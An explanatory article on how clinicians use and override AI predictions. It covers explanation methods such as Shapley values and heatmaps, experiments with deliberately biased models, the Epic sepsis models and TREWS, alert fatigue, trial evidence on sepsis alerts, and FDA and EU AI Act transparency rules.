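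Hospitals can start collecting better evidence without a trial by asking experts to record a decision before they see the advice, logging every override with its reason, and checking a sample against later test results. The check works only for conditions that a later test can confirm, and the hospital has to test patients whether or not the expert thought they were ill. Otherwise, when an expert wrongly rejects a warning and orders no test, the override will look correct.

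## What experts are shown about a model and its output

An expert deciding whether to override a model needs some way of telling good advice from bad, and a bare probability gives little help. The radiologists who double-counted evidence could not see what CheXpert had based its predictions on. The simulated cancer doctor went wrong for lack of one fact, the treatment that past patients had received. Developers and hospitals can supply three kinds of information, which people often lump together as "transparency":

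| Information about | Examples for a sepsis alert | A problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| This output | The readings that raised the score, their sources, the model's uncertainty | The score depends on a mistyped temperature |
| The model | Whose records it learned from, its intended use, its known failures | The training data included no children |
| Its record at this workplace | The share of last year's alerts on this ward that were right | Most alerts arrive after staff have already given antibiotics |

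One kind of information about a model can't replace another. A list of reasons for a sepsis alert won't show that the training data left out children. A developer's accuracy figures may not hold on a particular ward, because the share of alerts that are right depends on how common sepsis is there, so a nurse needs local figures to know how often to expect a correct alert.

Clinicians often don't learn how accurate, fair or risky an AI tool is, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that they need to know a system's intended use, limits, uncertainty and supporting evidence to rely on it sensibly. The experiments, though, have mostly tested explanations of individual outputs rather than information about the system as a whole.

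### How software attributes a prediction to its inputs

A common way to give such reasons is feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Take a small sepsis model with two inputs, heart rate and lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen:

| Heart rate | Lactate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5% |
| Fast | Normal | 10% |
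| Normal | High | 20% |
| Fast | High | 45% |

A patient with a fast heart rate and high lactate has a predicted risk of 45%, which is 40 points above the risk with normal readings. To divide up the 40 points, the software starts with the normal readings and switches in the patient's own readings one at a time. If heart rate goes first, it adds 5 points and lactate then adds 35. If lactate goes first, it adds 15 and heart rate then adds 25. The order is arbitrary, so the software averages over both:

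heart rate: (5 + 25) / 2 = 15 points

lactate: (15 + 35) / 2 = 25 points

These averages are called Shapley values. A popular method, SHAP, estimates them for models with dozens of inputs, where there are too many orders to try them all.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used a related method called Integrated Gradients. Their model is a neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The method moves all the readings gradually from those of a baseline patient to those of the real one, and tracks how much each reading changes the prediction along the way:

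attribution of reading i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the prediction for reading i

Here xᵢ is the real patient's reading and bᵢ is the baseline reading. Brown and colleagues used the median of 100 training cases as the baseline.

The points depend on the baseline. If the software compared the patient in the table with someone who already had a fast heart rate, heart rate would get no points and lactate would get 35. Both answers are correct, but a nurse can't interpret either without knowing the baseline.

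An attribution also describes the model, not the cause of the illness. In one of the cases, the patient's extra oxygen contributed heavily to the predicted risk. Doctors give oxygen to people who are struggling to breathe, so it was probably a sign that the patient was sicker rather than a source of harm.

Brown and colleagues also generated counterfactual explanations by searching for a small set of changes that would take a patient out of the riskiest 5%. For one patient, the changes were a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen. Someone who took this as advice and turned down the oxygen would lower the risk score but could kill the patient. Similarly, an attribution for the pneumonia model would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but someone who concluded that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous could put patients at risk.

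### Readable models or better tests

Experts can read some models directly, without a separate explanation. If a sepsis score gives one point for a fast heart rate and two for high lactate, and raises an alert at three, a nurse can check the alert by hand. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining "black boxes", which are models that are too complicated to follow or that a company keeps secret.

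Rudin's central argument is that an explanation of a black box is a simpler approximation of the model, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. When an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Even an explanation that matches every prediction can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both correlated with race. An explanation based on race might match the model's predictions well, but a defendant who read it would wrongly conclude that the model had used race.

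Heatmaps, the usual way to explain predictions about images, highlight the regions that most affected a prediction. Rudin shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look nearly identical, because a heatmap shows which regions the model used but not how it used them.

Readable models also make it easier to add outside information. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. An expert who can see a model's inputs knows which evidence it has already used and can try to avoid counting it twice. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms will contain an error. Rudin reports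 that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes is just as accurate as COMPAS.

The claim that readable models need not be less accurate is best supported for tables of meaningful measurements. The additive pneumonia model slightly outperformed random forests. Wallstén, Axton and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Integrating Explainable AI for Dynamic Risk Prediction*, likewise report no sign that a neural network predicted injury severity significantly better than simpler models. The claim is harder to defend for X-rays and free text. Rudin thinks developers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy, but concedes that readability is much harder to define for images. *No silver bullet* objects that nobody has rigorously defined a readable model. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, many real problems don't suit such models, and some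 argue that doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average, readable or not.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's distrust of explanations for black boxes and doubt that current explanation methods can help clinicians make decisions about individual patients. Their conclusion differs from Rudin's, in that they want developers to validate models rigorously, including on outside data, and oppose requiring explanations. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) gives a similar warning about after-the-fact explanations.

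Rudin would replace an unreadable model, while Ghassemi and colleagues would use it if it passed enough tests. The asthma rule is a good argument for Rudin's approach. Validation on past records from another hospital would probably have confirmed the rule, because asthma patients there would also have received fast treatment and survived. A doctor reading the model could see the error at once, but this depends on the doctor looking and on the error being as easy to recognise as that one was.

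### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

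Each clinician was meant to judge two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six cases and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as low bone density in the oldest patients.

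Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate. The predictions changed that by:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. It may have helped a little, but the clinicians were still less accurate than they had been without a model.

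This is good evidence for Ghassemi's doubts, at least about heatmaps, but it doesn't test Rudin's alternative. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and that age is a poor reason for this diagnosis. A readable model would have listed "aged 80 or over" among its reasons. Some clinicians would have objected to that, but others might have accepted it, since pneumonia is more common in old people.

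### Later trials

Newer explanations are given in words, and the results are more mixed. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. On those figures, explanations raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time. For an AI that is right in 80% of cases, the gain is 0.8 × 6.3 − 0.2 × 4.9, or about 4 points. But explanations could produce that gain simply by persuading people to agree with the AI more often, and they lower accuracy when the AI is wrong, which is when the human is needed to catch the error.

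An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. Explanations that merely made the advice more persuasive would have produced the same result.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. They left GPT-4's mistakes in the output. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the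 short answer.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their data make this doubtful. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, which were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave a short answer. Radiologists shown the reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for whether the advice was right. But the reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, although this left fewer cases and removed those where the format made the most difference.

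When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time with the step-by-step argument and about 31% with the short answer. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed GPT-4's wrong first choice 80% of the time. It is surprising that the list did worst, because doctors make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The formats had errors on partly different cases, which may explain some of the gap.

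A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes a smaller experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Other studies are more favourable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites one that included both right and wrong recommendations and found that performance was better overall with explanations.

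Experience may explain part of the variation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which seeing explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI's errors, while experienced doctors resisted those errors better. It argues that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to the AI's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Most of these results fit that view.

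### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians nevertheless say they want explanations. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and doctors five high-risk cases with feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules. All three types increased participants' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it. Attributions increased both the most, and nearly half of participants wanted several types together. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), eight of the heart specialists and other professionals interviewed also wanted a combination, and one suggested showing a quick attribution by default, with more detail on request. Neither result shows that explanations improve decisions, and more trust in a model is an improvement only if its predictions are reliable.

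In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them alerts from a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning system. Two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. In one case, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that later triggered the early warning system, but the second method didn't list that sign.

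The disagreement didn't worry the participants much, as long as the alert was right. They planned to examine the patient anyway, and several valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. They thought explanations would help most with complex patients, with junior staff and when a tool was new. Many also asked for trends instead of single readings, the patient's history, and some measure of the model's certainty. One doctor would trust a system sooner if it had been shown to beat clinicians in a similar hospital with similar electronic systems.

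This attitude is sensible when an alert only sends someone to the bedside, but riskier when the explanation is meant to help a clinician decide whether to believe the alert. Participants preferred reasons that matched their own view of the patient. One doctor favoured a method because "it fits with my ground truth". But a plausible reason may not be the one the model used, and the reasons given for a faulty model's output can also be plausible. Every alert in the interviews was correct, so the interviews can't show how participants would have treated a false one.

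Researchers have done much less to test the request for local evidence. A ward could easily try a monthly count of right and wrong alerts. Staff may need one, as shown by the physicians who kept trusting meaningless labels.

### Cues for sepsis treatment

Explanations usually accompany a conclusion that the expert can accept or reject. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a display as a set of separate pieces of information, any of which might change how a doctor thinks. The researchers observed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complicated sepsis patients. The doctors had to decide how much fluid to give, whether to remove fluid with diuretics, and whether to use vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

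For each patient, the software found the 100 most similar cases in past records and drew eight kinds of cue from them:

- what was typical about the patient
- what was unusual
- the risk of a bad outcome
- whether that risk differed between treatments
- how often other doctors had chosen a treatment
- whether most of them had chosen the same one
- the mere mention of a treatment
- a recommended treatment

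The cues had different effects. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics in some form. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving diuretics, and nine of them did. One of the six doctors without AI considered it. For another patient, the software flagged a history of heart valve disease, which seemed to conflict with a recent normal scan. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked further and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. The flag was useful to them even though their conclusion went against the treatment the model favoured. Lists of typical features had no visible effect.

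Doctors wanted little more than confirmation on steps that guidelines already settle. They were more interested in help with decisions on which colleagues differ, such as how much fluid to give, and preferred what one called "true data", meaning results from identifiable similar patients. The study did not measure whether any cue led to better treatment, and only five or six doctors saw each display for a given patient.

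Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) did measure this in a larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician judged four to six difficult cases, one of them without AI. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

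| Advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Showing physicians a single recommendation did significantly better than showing them options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by making them think for themselves. No format did significantly better than no AI, though the single recommendation came fairly close to significance (p = 0.077).

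Physicians shown a single recommendation did much better than they would have by simply following it, partly because they often adjusted it. When the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan, and these choices were top-rated far more often than choices further away. But poor recommendations still influenced them. They chose exactly the recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

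The simplest display did best, and the reasons may have more to do with attention than with explanation. Some physicians found conflicting options frustrating, and many of those who saw options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One participant felt as if "someone else was watching over me". All the cases were difficult, and the model did worse on difficult cases than overall, so the displays might rank differently with a stronger model or routine patients. The specialists' ratings are also opinions about treatments rather than measurements of patient outcomes.

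### What the law requires

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends partly on whether the software's recommendations are explained. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software for professionals is exempt from device regulation only if it meets several conditions. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so a chest X-ray model is still a device however well its developers explain it.

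To meet the review test, FDA guidance from 2022 asks developers to describe in plain language the intended use, the patients, the data behind the algorithm, the validation results and the known limits, which is mostly information about the model. Software for time-critical decisions fails the test because clinicians have no time to review the basis for its recommendations, and the guidance lists sepsis alarms as an example of software that counts as a device. Under the 2022 guidance, software also had to offer a list of options to stay outside regulation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

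A product that fails the test comes under FDA oversight but is not banned. A substantial share of the AI devices that the agency had cleared or approved by 2021 were black boxes, according to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*.

From January 2025, a separate federal rule required developers who supply a predictive model with certified health-records software to give users access to 31 facts about the model, including its intended use, training data, uses to avoid and external validation results. The list includes accuracy on local data, but a developer may mark that entry as unavailable. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals need to check whether they still apply before relying on them.

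The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many AI medical devices, as well as software that classifies emergency calls or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the data it was trained on. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

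The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for emergency-call and triage software, and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need outside certification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The outcome of that proposal determines whether the duties already apply to emergency-call and triage software.

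Neither article specifies a test of whether the people overseeing a system catch its errors. A provider could run one before launch by giving clinicians deliberately faulty outputs, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and counting how many they reject.

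## Hospital alerts and the staff who answer them

Clinicians in an experiment on faulty outputs usually have one case in front of them and nothing else to do. In a hospital, an alert reaches a nurse or doctor who is looking after other patients, and it helps only if the patient then gets useful care sooner than they would have anyway. That takes several steps, and any of them can fail:

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
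|---|---|---|
| Record | Staff enter vital signs and test results | The blood test isn't back yet |
| Score | The model turns the readings into a risk score | The score rises only after doctors have begun treatment |
| Threshold | A high enough score triggers an alert | The hospital copied its cut-off from a different hospital |
| Person alerted | A nurse or doctor reads the alert | They have got used to closing such alerts unread |
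| Response | Somebody examines the patient | Nobody is free, or nobody knows whose job it is |
| Treatment | The patient gets antibiotics and fluids earlier | The patient has no infection, and the drugs do harm |

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a form of logistic regression, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

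The best-known outside validation covered 38,455 hospitalisations. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that it found an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model flagged 18% of all patients. Out of every 1,000 patients, the model therefore flagged about 180, of whom about 22 had sepsis, and missed another 44 who had it.

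One probable cause is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of the decision the alert was supposed to prompt. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when limited to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when limited to data from before they ordered a blood culture. The article concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion instead of physiology. That goes a little far, because any model does worse with less information, but an alert that becomes accurate only after the doctor has acted is still of little use to a hospital.

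### What changed in version 2

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees. Each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When each version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Staff would therefore deal with roughly half as many false alarms for each sepsis case caught.

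Missing data are still a problem in the first hour. Version 2's early scores are unreliable until the laboratory returns a complete blood count, so Epic recommends ignoring first-hour scores without one. Depending on the health system, between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria during that hour with no blood count available, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the analysis. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining sepsis patients catches only about 42% of all sepsis patients.

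Hospitals also can't copy each other's thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would miss many more patients.

The model's apparent accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined and which patients the test includes. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, so the scores could not influence treatment. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. But about two thirds of those visits were by emergency patients who went home. Very few of them had sepsis, and such patients are easy to rank below the sick ones. Among patients admitted from the emergency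 department, the AUC was only 0.75 under the definition the model was built to predict.

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, but neither study measured whether it improved patient outcomes. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Alert fatigue

Even a correct alert doesn't help if staff ignore it. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving many that were wrong or useless. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the first Epic model's alerts in 2023.

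Amusa and colleagues describe a worse case at two Duke University hospitals, which introduced alerts based on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a simple points system for vital signs. The software sent 175,357 alerts, and some patients triggered more than 100 in a day. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, which did not measurably reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. At that rate, if staff ignore correct and false alerts equally often, a model that flags 60% of sepsis cases leads to a response in only about 8% of all sepsis cases.

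Much of the burden comes from repetition. The Epic model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays high can trigger many alerts. Version 2 was right about as many as a quarter of the patients it flagged, but if every high score counted as an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence further alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

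At the University of California, San Diego, a sepsis model called COMPOSER sent each nurse an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, and the nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. After the hospitals introduced it, the death rate among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 17%. Researchers estimated this by comparing five months of use with the period before, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

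### How TREWS works

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records at three hospitals. Some of the researchers also work for Bayesian Health, a company involved in its development. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how TREWS fits into the staff's work.

After an alert, a doctor or other qualified clinician has to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. On the same page, nurses can record their assessment and doctors can order treatment. The page lists the readings the model used and stars the most important ones.

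Early feedback from clinicians led the developers to delay each alert until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. The delay shortens the warning time, but whoever goes to the bedside has something to check and is less likely to dismiss a correct alert because the patient still looks well.

The team turned TREWS on in the emergency department of one 285-bed hospital in November 2017 and spent about four months refining it before extending it to the other wards. They attended staff meetings and added a button for questions. In interviews, 20 of the hospital's doctors and nurses all preferred TREWS to the rule-based alert it had replaced. One doctor had found the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

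*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers two years of the system's use at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The system had flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients whom the researchers later identified as having sepsis. Emergency staff and clinicians who had dealt with an earlier alert were more likely to respond.

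The 38% for TREWS can't be compared directly with the 12% for the first Epic model. The 38% is the share of alerts that a clinician agreed with at the time, while the 12% is the share of flagged patients who met a definition of sepsis. The totals allow a closer comparison. Of the 31,591 TREWS alerts, about 8,000 (82% of 9,805), or roughly a quarter, were for patients who had sepsis by the researchers' later definition. That is about as good as version 2 of the Epic model at its best sites, and TREWS had a higher sensitivity, though the definitions still differ. The biggest difference between TREWS and the first Epic model in daily use may be that clinicians answered nine in ten TREWS alerts.

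*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits this mainly to clinicians' role in the design. That is plausible, but TREWS also had a better model, a different definition of sepsis and a development team on site, and nobody has tested these factors separately.

### Fast confirmation and survival

Taj and colleagues report that the main study of patient outcomes monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the alert had identified. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

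This result does not show that the alert saved lives, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The two groups differed in how quickly a clinician confirmed it, and clinicians don't confirm alerts at random. Suppose that 500 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and another 500 have vague signs and a 20% risk. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones, and the speed of confirmation has no effect on anyone's survival:

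| | Obvious cases | Vague cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed quickly | 400 | 200 | 40 + 40 = 80 of 600 (13.3%) |
| All others | 100 | 300 | 10 + 60 = 70 of 400 (17.5%) |

Even though the alert had no effect, the death rate is 4.2 percentage points lower among the patients with fast confirmation, a larger difference than in the real study.

The researchers adjusted for how the patients presented and how ill they were, but only as far as the records captured this, and it is hard to tell from a record how obvious a case looked at the bedside. The ward's workload matters too, because an overstretched team will be slow to confirm alerts and to provide other care. But if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, the study understates the benefit.

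The adoption study has the same weakness. When staff confirmed an alert quickly, the patient's first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours earlier than for other patients. But a doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm the alert and order antibiotics at the same time, and would have ordered them without the alert.

Randomly choosing which wards or patients get alerts avoids these problems. A hospital that can't do this can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly as ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design on four general medical units, with alerts from another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index. Results from this design apply mainly to patients near the threshold, who are not the sickest.

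### Who gets the alert

Most alerts go to the patient's own nurse or doctor, who knows the patient but may be the busiest person available. Some hospitals send them to somebody else.

At 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in the United States, a model scores ward patients every hour, and nurses at a remote site review the scores to screen out false alarms before alerting ward staff. The hospitals introduced the programme at different times, so researchers could compare hospitals that had it with hospitals that did not yet have it. Among 43,949 hospitalisations that triggered an alert, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme, after adjustment, or about three deaths avoided for every 1,000 eligible patients. Comparing hospitals over the same period is better than comparing one hospital before and after, but the starting dates were not random, and hospitals that were ready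 earlier may have been improving in other ways.

A pharmacist can shorten another delay, between suspecting an infection and giving the drug. In a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one American centre, some patients' records showed a warning flag and the software automatically notified a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Kaiser result, although the study was small and can't separate the pharmacist's effect from the flag's.

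Alerts can also go to the hospital's rapid response team, a small group of critical care staff who go to ward patients whose condition is getting worse. Normally a nurse decides whether to call the team. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of nurses' experiences, cites evidence that late calls lead to longer stays and more deaths. With an automatic alert, the team's involvement no longer depends on one nurse's willingness to risk a false alarm.

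According to Becker's Hospital Review, RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey first adjusted the Epic Deterioration Index because it was too sensitive, then divided the scores into green, yellow and red, with red starting at 60. It chose to alert the response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) describes the results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The team was called out in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

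Those death rates imply a fall of about 24% in the odds of dying. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the fall was 18%, so part of the improvement came from a change in the patients. The alerts may not account for all of the rest, because the hospitals also trained staff and raised awareness of deteriorating patients. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, credited the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

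Taj and colleagues conclude from their review that the benefit seems to depend as much on who gets the alert and what they do as on the model's accuracy. The evidence fits that view but doesn't test it, because none of these studies sent the same model's alerts to two different kinds of staff. They therefore can't show whether a pharmacist, a remote nurse or a response team is the best choice.

### A simple rule with an organised response

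The SCREEN trial, published in JAMA in 2025, did not use machine learning, so it gives some idea of what the staff's response to alerts can achieve by itself. It covered 60,055 patients on 43 wards in five Saudi hospitals. According to Critical Care Reviews, its software raised an alert when a patient had two of three signs, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, within 12 hours. Nurses and doctors then followed a set procedure, which included examining the patient and considering tests, fluids and antibiotics.

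At first the software ran on every ward without showing its alerts. The researchers then made the alerts visible on one group of wards after another, in random order. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, wards have visible alerts mostly in the later months, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison.

In this case the change was the Covid-19 pandemic. Of the patients on wards with visible alerts, 11.8% had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The raw death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The benefit therefore appears only after adjustment and depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic.

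There are other reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. Only about 15% of patients on the wards with visible alerts triggered one, so deaths among them would have to fall by more than 15% unless nearly all the deaths were in that group. Care also changed only modestly. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, but only 14.2% of those patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10.3% when the alerts were silent. The share who got intravenous fluids in that time rose from 6.8% to 14.4%.

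More treatment may also have done some harm. Patients on wards with visible alerts had more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, and more of them started dialysis. But fewer needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer picked up drug-resistant bacteria.

If the 15% reduction in deaths is real, a three-item rule with an organised response did about as well as the machine-learning programmes, whose estimated reductions range from 16% at Kaiser to 19% for TREWS. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the studies used different designs and counted deaths among different patients. Still, these figures provide no evidence that the more sophisticated models saved more lives.

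Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, surveyed the English trusts that run hospitals with emergency departments. Of the 85 with electronic records, 59 had digital sepsis alerts, most of them simple rules based on NEWS2, the current version of the score that Duke had used. They found no sign that any trust used an algorithm learned from data.

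The researchers also examined deaths among patients with serious infections at four trusts. Mortality fell at all four after they introduced sepsis screening tools. After the researchers adjusted for the kinds of patients admitted and for existing trends, only one trust had a statistically significant fall linked to its digital alert. This is a reason to be cautious about the results from New Jersey and San Diego, which also compare periods before and after an alert was introduced.

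Hospital staff said in interviews that the alerts worked better on general wards than in intensive care, where staff watch patients closely anyway. They also said it helped to have an emergency outreach team available day and night, and not to have several alert systems competing for attention. These conditions don't depend on the algorithm, and they may explain why a similar score achieved so little at Duke.

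The model could still matter, because a response team can visit only a limited number of patients. Version 2 of the Epic model produces fewer false alarms for each case it catches, so a team of the same size could answer more of its alerts properly.

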